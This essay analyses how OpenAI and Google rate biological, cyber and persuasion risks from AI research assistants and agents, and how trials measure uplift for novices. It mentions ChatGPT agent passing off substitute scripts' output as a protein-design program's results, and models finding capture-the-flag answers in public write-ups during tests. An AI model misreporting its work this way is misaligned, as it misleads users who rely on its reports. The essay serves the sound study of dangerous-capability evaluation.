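The lack of a practical test also weakens the case for alarm. Measuring uplift requires giving the same task to people with the system and to similar people without it. OpenAI did not report such a comparison for deep research, even for the experts it said the product could help. It inferred the help from answers to questions and from specialists' judgement. Both the medium rating and the decision not to go higher were therefore informed opinions about uplift.

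OpenAI warned that its confidence intervals can be too narrow for small datasets. They measure how much a score varies when the model attempts the same questions again, but not how much it would vary with different questions. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so the gap between 28% and 27% amounts to about one question.

OpenAI's view that its scores are a lower bound makes sense for questions with right answers. It's less clear that the scores are a lower bound on a person's ability to use good answers to carry out a successful attack, since a test can just as easily overestimate that ability.

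### What browsing added

A chatbot without web access can also answer biology questions. If deep research's scores came from what the model had learned in training, its ability to search would add little danger, and the objection that everything is public would apply mainly to its training data. OpenAI's comparisons with and without browsing help separate the effect of search from that of training.

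Deep research's test scores are harder to interpret than they look because of contamination, which OpenAI used to mean that a model gets a high score without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Developers usually worry that the questions and answers were in the training data, but a model that browses can also look up the answers during the test. OpenAI had already run into this problem with GAIA, a public set of research questions that it used to advertise the product. It found that the answers had leaked widely and blocked several websites to keep the test fair.

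Browsing raised scores slightly on most of the biology tests. It added about one percentage point on ProtocolQA, two on BioLP-Bench, three on WMDP Biology and apparently four on tacit knowledge.

Virology troubleshooting provides the best evidence in the card that searching adds to what the model can do for someone, because nobody had published those questions. OpenAI reported that browsing improved the score because the model found useful information, with no access to earlier solutions. The model had to work out what it needed to know, find it and apply it to a problem that no web page described. A search engine doesn't give a non-expert this kind of help.

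The cybersecurity tests point the other way. OpenAI used more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional levels. In these hacking-competition exercises, a participant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text, the "flag". When the released model had up to 12 attempts at each challenge, browsing seemed to help a great deal. The share solved rose from 82% to 92% at high-school level, from 55% to 91% at collegiate level and from 47% to 70% at professional level.

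But these were public challenges, and people who solve them often publish write-ups of their solutions. OpenAI examined the runs and found that in many of them the model had come across crucial steps, or the flag itself, in such a write-up. It then excluded those runs and recalculated the success rate for a single attempt.

| Level | With browsing, all runs | With browsing, without runs that found hints or answers |
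|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

At professional level, the success rate fell by two fifths. At all three levels, the remaining success rate was within the margin of error of the rate for the model without browsing. OpenAI concluded that browsing may not have made the model meaningfully better at hacking, and that most of the apparent gain came from contamination.

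That is probably right, though removing runs is a rough method. A model may be more likely to look for hints when it is stuck, and well-known challenges, which have the most write-ups, may differ in difficulty from obscure ones. The remaining runs are therefore not quite a fair sample.

A research assistant is supposed to look up answers, even though doing so would be cheating in a test of skill, and a malicious user wouldn't mind that the model had copied the solution. If a test is meant to measure what a user can get out of the system, excluding every success that came from a web page could make the system look safer than it is.

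Still, such successes don't show uplift, because someone with a search engine could have found the same write-up. The flag from an old competition is also useless against any other system, and OpenAI noted that a new challenge has no published solution. So the hacking results mostly support the objection that a research assistant repeats what is already public, while the virology results suggest that it can sometimes do more.

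### Tests with tools the product lacked

The cybersecurity rating is weaker evidence about confinement than the biological one, because OpenAI tested the model with tools that subscribers didn't get. In the test, the model could run commands, much as a person would, on a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed. Subscribers got only the sandboxed Python tool, so the product could explain how someone might solve a challenge but couldn't connect to the vulnerable system and try.

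OpenAI also doubted that the challenges resembled real attacks. A participant knows a weakness exists, gets a hint about where to start and runs little or no risk. A real attacker has to tell important weaknesses from trivial ones, link several together over a long operation and avoid detection. For these reasons, OpenAI did not believe that releasing the model posed a significant risk to the general public, despite the Medium rating.

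The autonomy rating has the same limitation. It rested mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model repairs faults in real software projects. Deep research solved 68% of the 477 problems, 20 percentage points more than o1. It did badly on tests closer to real machine-learning research, winning at least a bronze medal in only 11% of 75 data science competitions, which kept its rating below High. All these tests required the model to edit files and run code in an environment that OpenAI had set up.

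These two ratings show that the model in the confined product could act fairly well when given the means. The restriction was part of the product, and OpenAI could lift it. Five months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it rated High in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent as combining deep research with a browser for carrying out tasks.

Persuasion takes only words. In one test, people compared the model's arguments with human replies from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. A random reply from any of the models OpenAI tested, including deep research, was rated more persuasive than a random human reply about 80 to 90% of the time. Deep research did less well in simulated games against GPT-4o. It persuaded GPT-4o to make a payment in 36% of conversations and tricked it into saying a code word in 24%, compared with 62%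 for o3-mini.

OpenAI thought that anyone running a mass persuasion campaign would prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. So the practical limit was deep research's cost and speed, and a cheaper, faster system would not have that limit even if it were also confined to gathering information.

The biological rating bears most directly on confinement because it concerns severe harm and the tests required only capabilities the product had. The model read a question, sometimes searched the web, and answered.

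### Why the nuclear result was different

The same CBRN category also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI did not give these a separate level, but it believed deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop them.

This was not because the model did badly on the questions. OpenAI used two unpublished multiple-choice tests by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on topics relevant to preventing the spread of weapons, and deep research did slightly better on it than o1. The other had 87 questions requiring expert or tacit knowledge. Deep research got 74% right, the best result of any model compared.

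That is about as good as its score on the tacit knowledge test in biology. The conclusions differed partly because of what a person needs besides knowledge. Fissile material and the facilities for producing it are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to hide. In the earlier formula, *d* is close to zero for almost everyone, so raising *k* has very little effect.

This is the card's strongest example of a limit on what people can do with information. But the limit comes from controls on materials, which would protect just as well against someone helped by a library, a corrupt professor or an AI system with no restrictions. Confining the AI to information gathering therefore adds little protection. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson for biology, where it called for better physical security around materials that could contribute to a threat, to prepare for a world with much lower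 informational barriers.

The nuclear finding, that deep research "cannot meaningfully assist," covers only the parts of weapons development that OpenAI could test. OpenAI used no classified information, so it could not assess some steps, and it wrote that a full evaluation would need the help of the US Department of Energy. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its main categories to a list of areas for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting.

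### Finding people

At the other extreme, some harms need no special materials and hardly any skill. One is compiling scattered personal details, which OpenAI had warned about.

OpenAI tested how well the model followed its policy on personal data, under which it should refuse to give out things like a private person's home address even when the address is online. The released version scored 0.96 out of 1 on 55 requests written by people and 0.98 on 200 synthetic ones. A version without the safeguards scored 0.69 and 0.78, which suggests that the underlying system would often have complied with requests that OpenAI wanted it to refuse.

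The card also reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions covering 18 kinds of facts about people, which OpenAI used to check how often the model made things up. Deep research answered 86% correctly, against 55% for o1 and 50% for GPT-4o. Some of its supposed errors were cases where it had found newer information than the test's answers contained, such as a well-known person's additional children. OpenAI rightly presented this as progress on accuracy, but it also means that the product had become much better at finding out about people, or at least those with some public record.

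A stalker who has an address only needs to travel there, so *d* is high, and the lack of an action stage does very little to protect the victim. The harm can be terrible for one person, but it is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

The outside tester who located a violent group's channels got a similar result about an organisation. OpenAI cited it as an example of how web research might lead the model to give more detail than its other models would. The example shows that the product could do this at least once, but not how long the same search would have taken by hand. A journalist or a police officer might also have asked for the same list.

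## Ratings of systems that can act, and of later models

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined deep research with a browser and a terminal for running code, and it could complete a purchase or send an email. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, a level above deep research. OpenAI's reasons for the higher rating were mostly about finding and combining information. If a malicious user gained most from a system's ability to act, one would expect the browser to feature heavily in those reasons.

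### Small gains that add up

By then, a High rating in biology meant that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do so, and called the rating a precaution. Its earlier models had been close to this threshold, and the agent was a little better. OpenAI reasoned that each recent improvement might seem minor, but several together could take a model past the threshold.

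This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, because a company that waited for one large jump could release a long series of models, each barely more capable than one it had already accepted. But a rating reached this way is poor evidence about any particular new feature, since OpenAI did not find that the agent had reached the threshold, let alone that the browser was the reason.

On OpenAI's written biology tests, the agent scored much like earlier models. It did no better than they did on virology troubleshooting. It had the highest score on ProtocolQA, the test of correcting errors in published laboratory protocols, but was still below the median expert's 42%. (OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3 with browsing, which would have put o3 just above the median expert. The figure fell after OpenAI did more to remove contamination.)

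The specialists from Signature Science again tried to get help with novel threats. They found that the agent could effectively pull together published work but gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing something new, feasible and dangerous.

### Where searching helped

Eight staff at SecureBio, which had written the virology questions, tried a version of the agent that had not had safety training. They found it roughly level with o3 on tasks where retrieving and analysing several sources helps little, and better on tasks where it helps a lot. They thought this gave the agent some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious person.

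Their main evidence came from World-Class Biology, a test of expertise that only a few scientists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depend mainly on a thorough literature search, for example because a single publication contains the answer. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. On 15 hard virology questions from another test, which SecureBio had not chosen for their reliance on searching, the agent failed just as o3 did.

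Ten questions is a very small test. If o3 had a 15% chance of answering each one correctly, it would get four or more right by luck about one time in twenty. SecureBio also chose questions that o3 tended to fail, so some of o3's low average may reflect bad luck that would not recur in fresh runs.

Partway through SecureBio's testing, the product's behaviour seemed to change. The agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches, reasoning and code, and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. It then scored below o3 on two further sets of questions. This was not a planned experiment, and each set had only ten questions, but like the main result, it suggests that the agent's advantage came more from the searching than from the underlying model.

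Two virologists experienced with dangerous human viruses also spent about ten hours trying to get hazardous help from the agent. They noticed that its citations and links were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle a complex request in one go, from background knowledge to practical assistance. An AI research assistant could do all of this without a browser that can make purchases.

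The agent had mixed results when SecureBio asked it to use tools. It was nearly perfect on a design task that required only writing code. In another task, it could not install or run the specialist protein-design program it was asked to use, so it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the program's. A user who believed the output came from the program would have been worse off than one who had not asked the agent.

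### Near-expert answers with costly mistakes

OpenAI separately invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours testing a version that had no safety training. They gave it non-agentic tasks, such as troubleshooting and specialist questions, and agentic tasks, such as operating biological design software. Its answers approached those of a specialist on the non-agentic tasks, but it was weaker on the agentic ones, possibly because of technical glitches and incomplete responses. The average success rating across all tasks was about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

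The experts expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring disciplines most, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. In the earlier formula, such people have a fairly high *d*, so an increase in *k* helps them a lot. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

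But the agent also gave incorrect details, which the experts thought could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. A person who can't tell which detail is wrong may never find out why the work failed. These errors are a serious obstacle and a reason to be less alarmed by the agent's high marks. A confined system that made the same errors would present the same obstacle, though, and the obstacle should shrink as models improve.

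The experts' scores are opinions formed in an afternoon, and none of the experts had a novice try the help they were rating. OpenAI did give a written quiz to people without a biology background, but that quiz belongs with the other trials on novices.

### No higher rating for hacking

OpenAI judged the agent's hacking ability comparable to o3's and below High. The agent did slightly better than o3 and o4-mini on collegiate capture-the-flag challenges and slightly worse on high-school and professional ones. OpenAI also had the models attack two simulated networks, one resembling a small online retailer's. No model reached the goal unaided or with a rough plan, and they succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code.

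OpenAI raised the rating in biology, where most of the evidence was about answers, but not in hacking, where action matters most. In the hacking tests, OpenAI gave every model the same command line and hacking tools, and reported the results without browsing. The tests therefore compared the models' skill, not what a subscriber could do with each product, so they can't show that the ability to act adds little.

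The biological comparison has similar problems. ChatGPT agent ran on a newer model than deep research and was better at retrieving sources. OpenAI had also rewritten its framework between the two releases. SecureBio compared the agent mainly with o3, which isn't a research product. The obvious experiment would give similar people the same model with and without its action tools, but OpenAI reported no such experiment.

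Although the agent could act, OpenAI's reasons for rating it High would have applied almost unchanged to a system that could not. However, the agent's poor performance on agentic tasks may only reflect how unreliable such systems were in mid-2025, and a more reliable agent could give a malicious user much more practical help.

### How developers word their thresholds

A developer's rating of a confined system depends on whether it defines danger as help the system gives a person or as work the system does itself. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows for both definitions. OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as the foundation of its approach in May, and it applied the same definitions to new models in September.

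Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets one critical capability level for CBRN threats and one for cyber attacks. A model that reaches either level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no safeguards.

| Threshold | Biological (Google: CBRN) | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives meaningful help that enables someone with basic relevant training to create a known threat | Removes bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
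| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment without a human | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or devises and executes new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Google, critical capability level | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

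OpenAI's biology levels are mostly about models helping people because it worries that more people will be able to carry out attacks, which would make attacks more likely and more frequent. Its cyber levels are mostly about automation because it worries that automation will greatly increase the volume of attacks that people already know how to carry out, and so upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

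Withholding action should therefore count for more in cyber, although a report can still contain an attack program for its reader to run.

Google defines its cyber threshold, like its CBRN threshold, in terms of the help a model provides, so a cyber threshold need not depend on automation. Confinement can also count in a system's favor in principle, because Google refers to "additional expected harm." Expected harm depends on both how likely an attack is to succeed and how bad it would be, and a system that can't help carry out a plan should raise that likelihood less. A confined system might therefore fall below Google's threshold when an otherwise identical agent would not, but that finding would concern average risk and would not establish a bound.

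However, Google doesn't seem to rely on this. The safeguards it lists as possible responses to misuse include safety training, monitoring, action against accounts, user verification and rewards for reporting weaknesses. It lists "limiting affordances", which means restricting what a system can do, only among its safeguards against misaligned models and the risks of automated AI research. Google's lists are also examples, but OpenAI independently made the same division, including restrictions on action under misalignment and leaving them out under misuse.

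The two companies have moved in opposite directions on less severe risks. OpenAI dropped its Medium level in 2025, and a year later Google added a "tracked" level for CBRN help that could lead to significant but not severe harm. A research assistant that helps with a small attack could now reach a named level at Google but not at OpenAI.

Google measures how much a model helps compared with a world without generative AI, a baseline much like OpenAI's. But when it decides whether a release is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models offer. Google reasons that its own release adds less risk if a rival's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards. A model can therefore reach the threshold and still be acceptable to release partly because similar help is already available elsewhere.

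### Biology in late 2026: still a precaution

More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still called its biological rating "precautionary". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, rates the model High in biology based on four written tests. OpenAI chose these tests because it thinks learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices. The model beat the expert-based threshold on three of the four tests if refusals count as correct answers.

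| Test | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The result on tacit knowledge depends on the adjustment for refusals. The model refused or gave a deliberately incomplete answer to more than a quarter of the test's 60 questions. Counting every refusal as a success gives an upper limit on what the model knows, since it would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. Excluding these questions gives a score of about 86%, which is still above the threshold.

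The exception is ProtocolQA, on which GPT-6 Astra performs at about the level of the median expert. The large gap reported for deep research has therefore closed, but the model remains well below the best scientists. OpenAI thinks two of the other tests may now be too easy to be useful and is considering retiring them. If it does, the case for High will rest on one clear pass and one clear failure, at least until OpenAI finds replacements.

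None of the four tests requires laboratory work. OpenAI acknowledged that practical studies might eventually change its conclusion, so the High rating could turn out to be too cautious.

For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of biological experiments, such as how changing a protein affects its function. GPT-6 Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. OpenAI said it found the thresholds for the three new tests difficult to set, and it consulted 14 outside experts about them.

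### Cyber in late 2026: a rating based on action

GPT-6 Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cyber, but on quite different evidence. OpenAI asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software. Experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Working with up to 64 subordinate agents, the model broke into a web browser after 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of the released product's protections, so OpenAI asked the model to adapt the attack, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. The model also gained unauthorized privileges on an operating system in less than 12 hours.

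Irregular, an outside security company, got somewhat less striking results. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

A subscriber to a confined research assistant does not get anything like 64 agents with debugging tools and a copy of the target to practise on. Confinement removes much of what led to GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating, so cyber is the better field for arguing that confinement limits misuse. But OpenAI ran its tests in a laboratory, where the model harmed no outside system. Most of the model's work was analysis, as defined in the four stages, and it produced a program that a person could have run.

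### GPT-6.2 and the simulated laboratory

OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI rates both Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on launch day, unlike deep research's system card.

SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October and delivered its final report four days before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biological capability and no "distinct step change". The model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. That was three points more than GPT-6 Astra and roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about human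 pathogens but worse on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, the test where ChatGPT agent had stood out on literature questions.

These results make it hard to argue that biological risk rises steadily with each release. Models score far above the median expert on the questions, so higher scores may also mean less than they once did. A few more points on a written test would do little to show what a person can do with the answers.

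OpenAI has also started to look at whether its models can act in biology. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. The laboratory was software and the organisms were harmless stand-ins, but the test is still relevant to the route to Critical in which a model connected to equipment does all the work.

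If models become good at running laboratories, confining them to information gathering will matter more in biology than it did for ChatGPT agent, at least for novices who lack practical skill.

### Ratings of models and not of products

The system cards for deep research and ChatGPT agent each covered a product, whereas the ratings of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra apply to models, which can run many products. OpenAI sometimes publishes more specific documents. The GPT-6 Astra card has an appendix on OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) reports results for a life sciences model on largely the same biology tests used for GPT-6 Astra.

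Google also assesses models rather than individual products. It assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they are materially more capable. It tries to account for products by testing models with scaffolding, the software and tools that developers build around a model. Under these rules, a new research product running on an unchanged model would not automatically need its own assessment.

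SecureBio's experience with ChatGPT agent suggests that a product's abilities depend on more than its underlying model. The agent did better than o3 when it searched at length and worse when it answered after 15 seconds. A rating of the underlying model can't measure how much a research product adds by searching for half an hour, opening obscure papers and reading a user's own files. OpenAI's comparisons of deep research with and without browsing partly measured this in early 2025, but for a much weaker model.

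SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores and warns that the results measure what the model can answer, not how much help users can get once safeguards are on. The same rating may therefore understate how much a product helps with a literature search and overstate what it will tell someone who asks how to make a weapon. The cyber rating may considerably overstate the danger of a confined product, because OpenAI established the Critical rating by giving the model tools that such a product withholds.

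## Trials of whether information helps novices

Three studies have measured uplift directly by comparing how novices perform with and without AI. They defined "novice" differently, and all used models available in 2025. People with AI were much better at answering hard biology questions. They were no better at finishing a series of tasks in a real laboratory, and the difference was small in two quizzes about known biological threats.

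In earlier trials in 2024, RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each had people plan or describe steps towards a biological attack. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from using AI, but the models they tested are long obsolete.

### Answering questions at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight kinds of biology problem that can be solved at a computer. They wanted to run a longer study than earlier trials, some of which also had only eight to ten participants.

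Their own written tests also relied on ten people, though each answered many questions. The ten came from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science, and spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with AI and without it, so each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did long coding and design tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Each usually did one task, either with AI or without.

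All participants could search the web. Those working with AI could also use models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could run Google's research assistant, Gemini Deep Research, once an hour. The overall result covers all these tools together, so it can't show how much the research assistant contributed.

With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so people with AI gave roughly three and a half times as many right answers. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. If accuracy itself had risen 4.16 times, it would have reached 21%.

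The difference between the odds ratio and the ratio of success rates is minor here because right answers were rare. For a task that half of people can already do, the same odds ratio of 4.16 would raise the success rate to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high. The effect it implies for a different task therefore depends on that task's starting success rate. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which would raise a starting accuracy of 5% to between 12% and 27%.

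Novices with AI outscored experts without it in virology and human pathogens, but not in molecular biology. On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. On the human pathogen test, novices rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. In molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these comparisons may understate their advantage over novices.

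People with AI were also more confident in their answers, with some justification. When they reported complete confidence, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI. Even with AI, a novice who acted only when certain would be wrong more than half the time.

### The task where AI did not help

Novices did no better with AI on one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem. They scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given all the novices the published paper behind the task before they started. The researchers think this meant the novices had to understand the right source rather than find it.

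If that explanation is right, much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding sources, which is a research assistant's job. It would also fit a narrower version of the objection that everything is already public, that someone who already has the right document gains little. But the models did not have the paper and had to find relevant literature themselves, and some refused to answer. Zhang and colleagues had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. One flawed task set is weak evidence for a general claim about where the benefit comes from.

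Another part of the study suggests that AI helped by correcting mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify what participants wrote, without telling it who had used AI. Major error corrections were 37 percentage points more common in responses written with AI, though the interval is very wide (5.6 to 66.5). How often people did their own research did not change significantly. Participants, however, most often rated explanations and information retrieval as AI's most useful contributions, and only 12% chose error detection.

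Correcting errors would matter more for misuse than finding sources, but the study doesn't settle how much each contributed.

The results also have ordinary limitations. Participants necessarily knew whether they were using AI. Some had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the models than most novices would. Ten people are too few to represent novices in general, however many questions they answer.

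### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

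Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a safer stand-in that cannot replicate by itself. For each task, participants got a goal and a well-equipped laboratory but no instructions. They had to choose a method, and materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

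The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the separate programs that developers use to detect and block dangerous exchanges. The models could advise people but did none of the lab work, so the trial was close to a direct test of how much an AI confined to providing information helps novices.

Hong and colleagues' preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. The other percentages in the table come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial.

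| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

People with AI finished about a fifth less often than people without it (5.2% against 6.6%, a risk ratio of 0.79), but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate from 6.6% to under 2% or raising it to about 17%. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

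The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result doesn't prove that AI is no help. The chance was that low because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had planned for, and fewer than the forecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* had predicted. The result still matters, because the trial was long and carefully blinded, and it would have come out very differently if AI had turned most novices into competent virus builders.

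### Signs of faster progress

Completion was a crude measure because hardly anyone finished, so Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at all but one, the final step of assembling DNA. From these data, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

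AI helped most clearly with growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among everyone who enrolled (P = 0.059). It was significant among those who attended nearly all the sessions, where 79.7% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because dropping out may be related to how well a person was doing.

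Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered. A modest benefit still seems more likely than none, but a threefold gain on a typical task is unlikely because it falls above the interval.

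*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees new to laboratory work tried to get bacteria to make a small protein fragment, using either an AI reasoning model or the internet alone. The pilot had no more than ten participants, so it can't do much to narrow the range left by the larger trial.

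### Quizzes on two known threats

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked people directly about making a weapon, which neither of these studies did. The participants were contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology and some experienced testers without a background in biosafety. They spent at least a day getting used to the agent, then took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and the other with the agent. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about creating a known biological threat.

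On one threat, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other threat, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

OpenAI tested whether the agent had a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. If d is 0.6, a typical person with the agent does better than about 73% of people without it. OpenAI found no evidence of an effect above that size. But this result doesn't rule out a smaller effect, so the actual size matters.

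OpenAI didn't publish the effect sizes, but the confidence intervals allow rough estimates. The average of 44.7% came from 38 people and had a margin of ±4.3 points. Dividing the margin by 1.96 and multiplying by the square root of 38 gives a standard deviation of about 13.5 points. The same calculation for the 48 people with the agent, whose margin was ±7.9 points, gives about 28. The pooled standard deviation is 22.7, so the gain of 5.8 points is a Cohen's d of about 0.26. For the other threat, the pooled standard deviation is about 27, so the loss of 0.9 points is a d of about −0.03.

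The 95% intervals run from roughly −0.2 to 0.7 for one threat and from −0.5 to 0.4 for the other. A large effect is unlikely for the first threat and very unlikely for the second, but a modest effect is quite possible for both. An effect of 0.26 would put the typical person with the agent ahead of about 60% of those without it.

Judging by the group sizes, people who took one quiz with the agent seem to have taken the other without it. If one group was more able, one result would be too high and the other too low, so their average, about 0.1, may be the fairest single estimate.

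The averages also hide a good deal of variation. On the quiz where scores rose, they were about twice as spread out with the agent as without it, so some people may have gained a lot while others gained nothing or lost time. (On the other quiz, both groups varied widely.)

### What the safeguards explain

The quizzes were part of OpenAI's safeguard testing, and participants apparently used the agent with its safeguards on. OpenAI had trained it to refuse this kind of request and added monitors to block dangerous answers. A low score could therefore mean either that the underlying model lacked the information or that the safeguards blocked it. OpenAI reasonably presented the result as reassurance about the product, but the result does not show what a less protected version of the same model would do.

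Safeguards can't explain the laboratory result, because Hong and colleagues used models with the classifiers turned off. Safeguards also don't reliably prevent a large gain, since Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards and most of their participants gave no sign that the safeguards caused them trouble.

Two differences between the computer study and the quizzes probably matter more. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions were about troubleshooting and resembled ordinary science, which models will usually discuss, while OpenAI's quizzes were about making specific threats. Participants also had far less time in the quizzes, with an hour to write 10 to 15 long answers, or four to six minutes for each. A single run of deep research can take half an hour, so an agent that works in a similar way may hardly have had time to help.

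### From written tests to the bench

The AI group in the laboratory could use o3. According to a post from the AI evaluation group METR (2026) by one of the trial's authors, o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on written questions about troubleshooting in their own specialities. Yet novices with o3 and several other leading models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices with a search engine.

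One reason is that answering a question is different from doing the work. Zhang and colleagues measured something close to *k* in the earlier formula (getting the knowledge). Hong and colleagues measured *k* × *d* (getting the knowledge and carrying out the plan) for each task. The core sequence required success at three tasks. A threefold rise in *k* will barely show if *d* is very low, especially in a trial with 153 people.

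Active Site compares the written tests to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't show how well a person will drive. The participants also seem to have noticed that written knowledge differs from practical skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how healthy cells look or how to hold an instrument. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

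People also get less out of models than the models can provide. On the molecular biology test in the computer study, a model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices who could use models scored 25.3%. On another set of biology questions, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, on which novices with AI beat even the best model alone, though a few participants had found questions from that test online.

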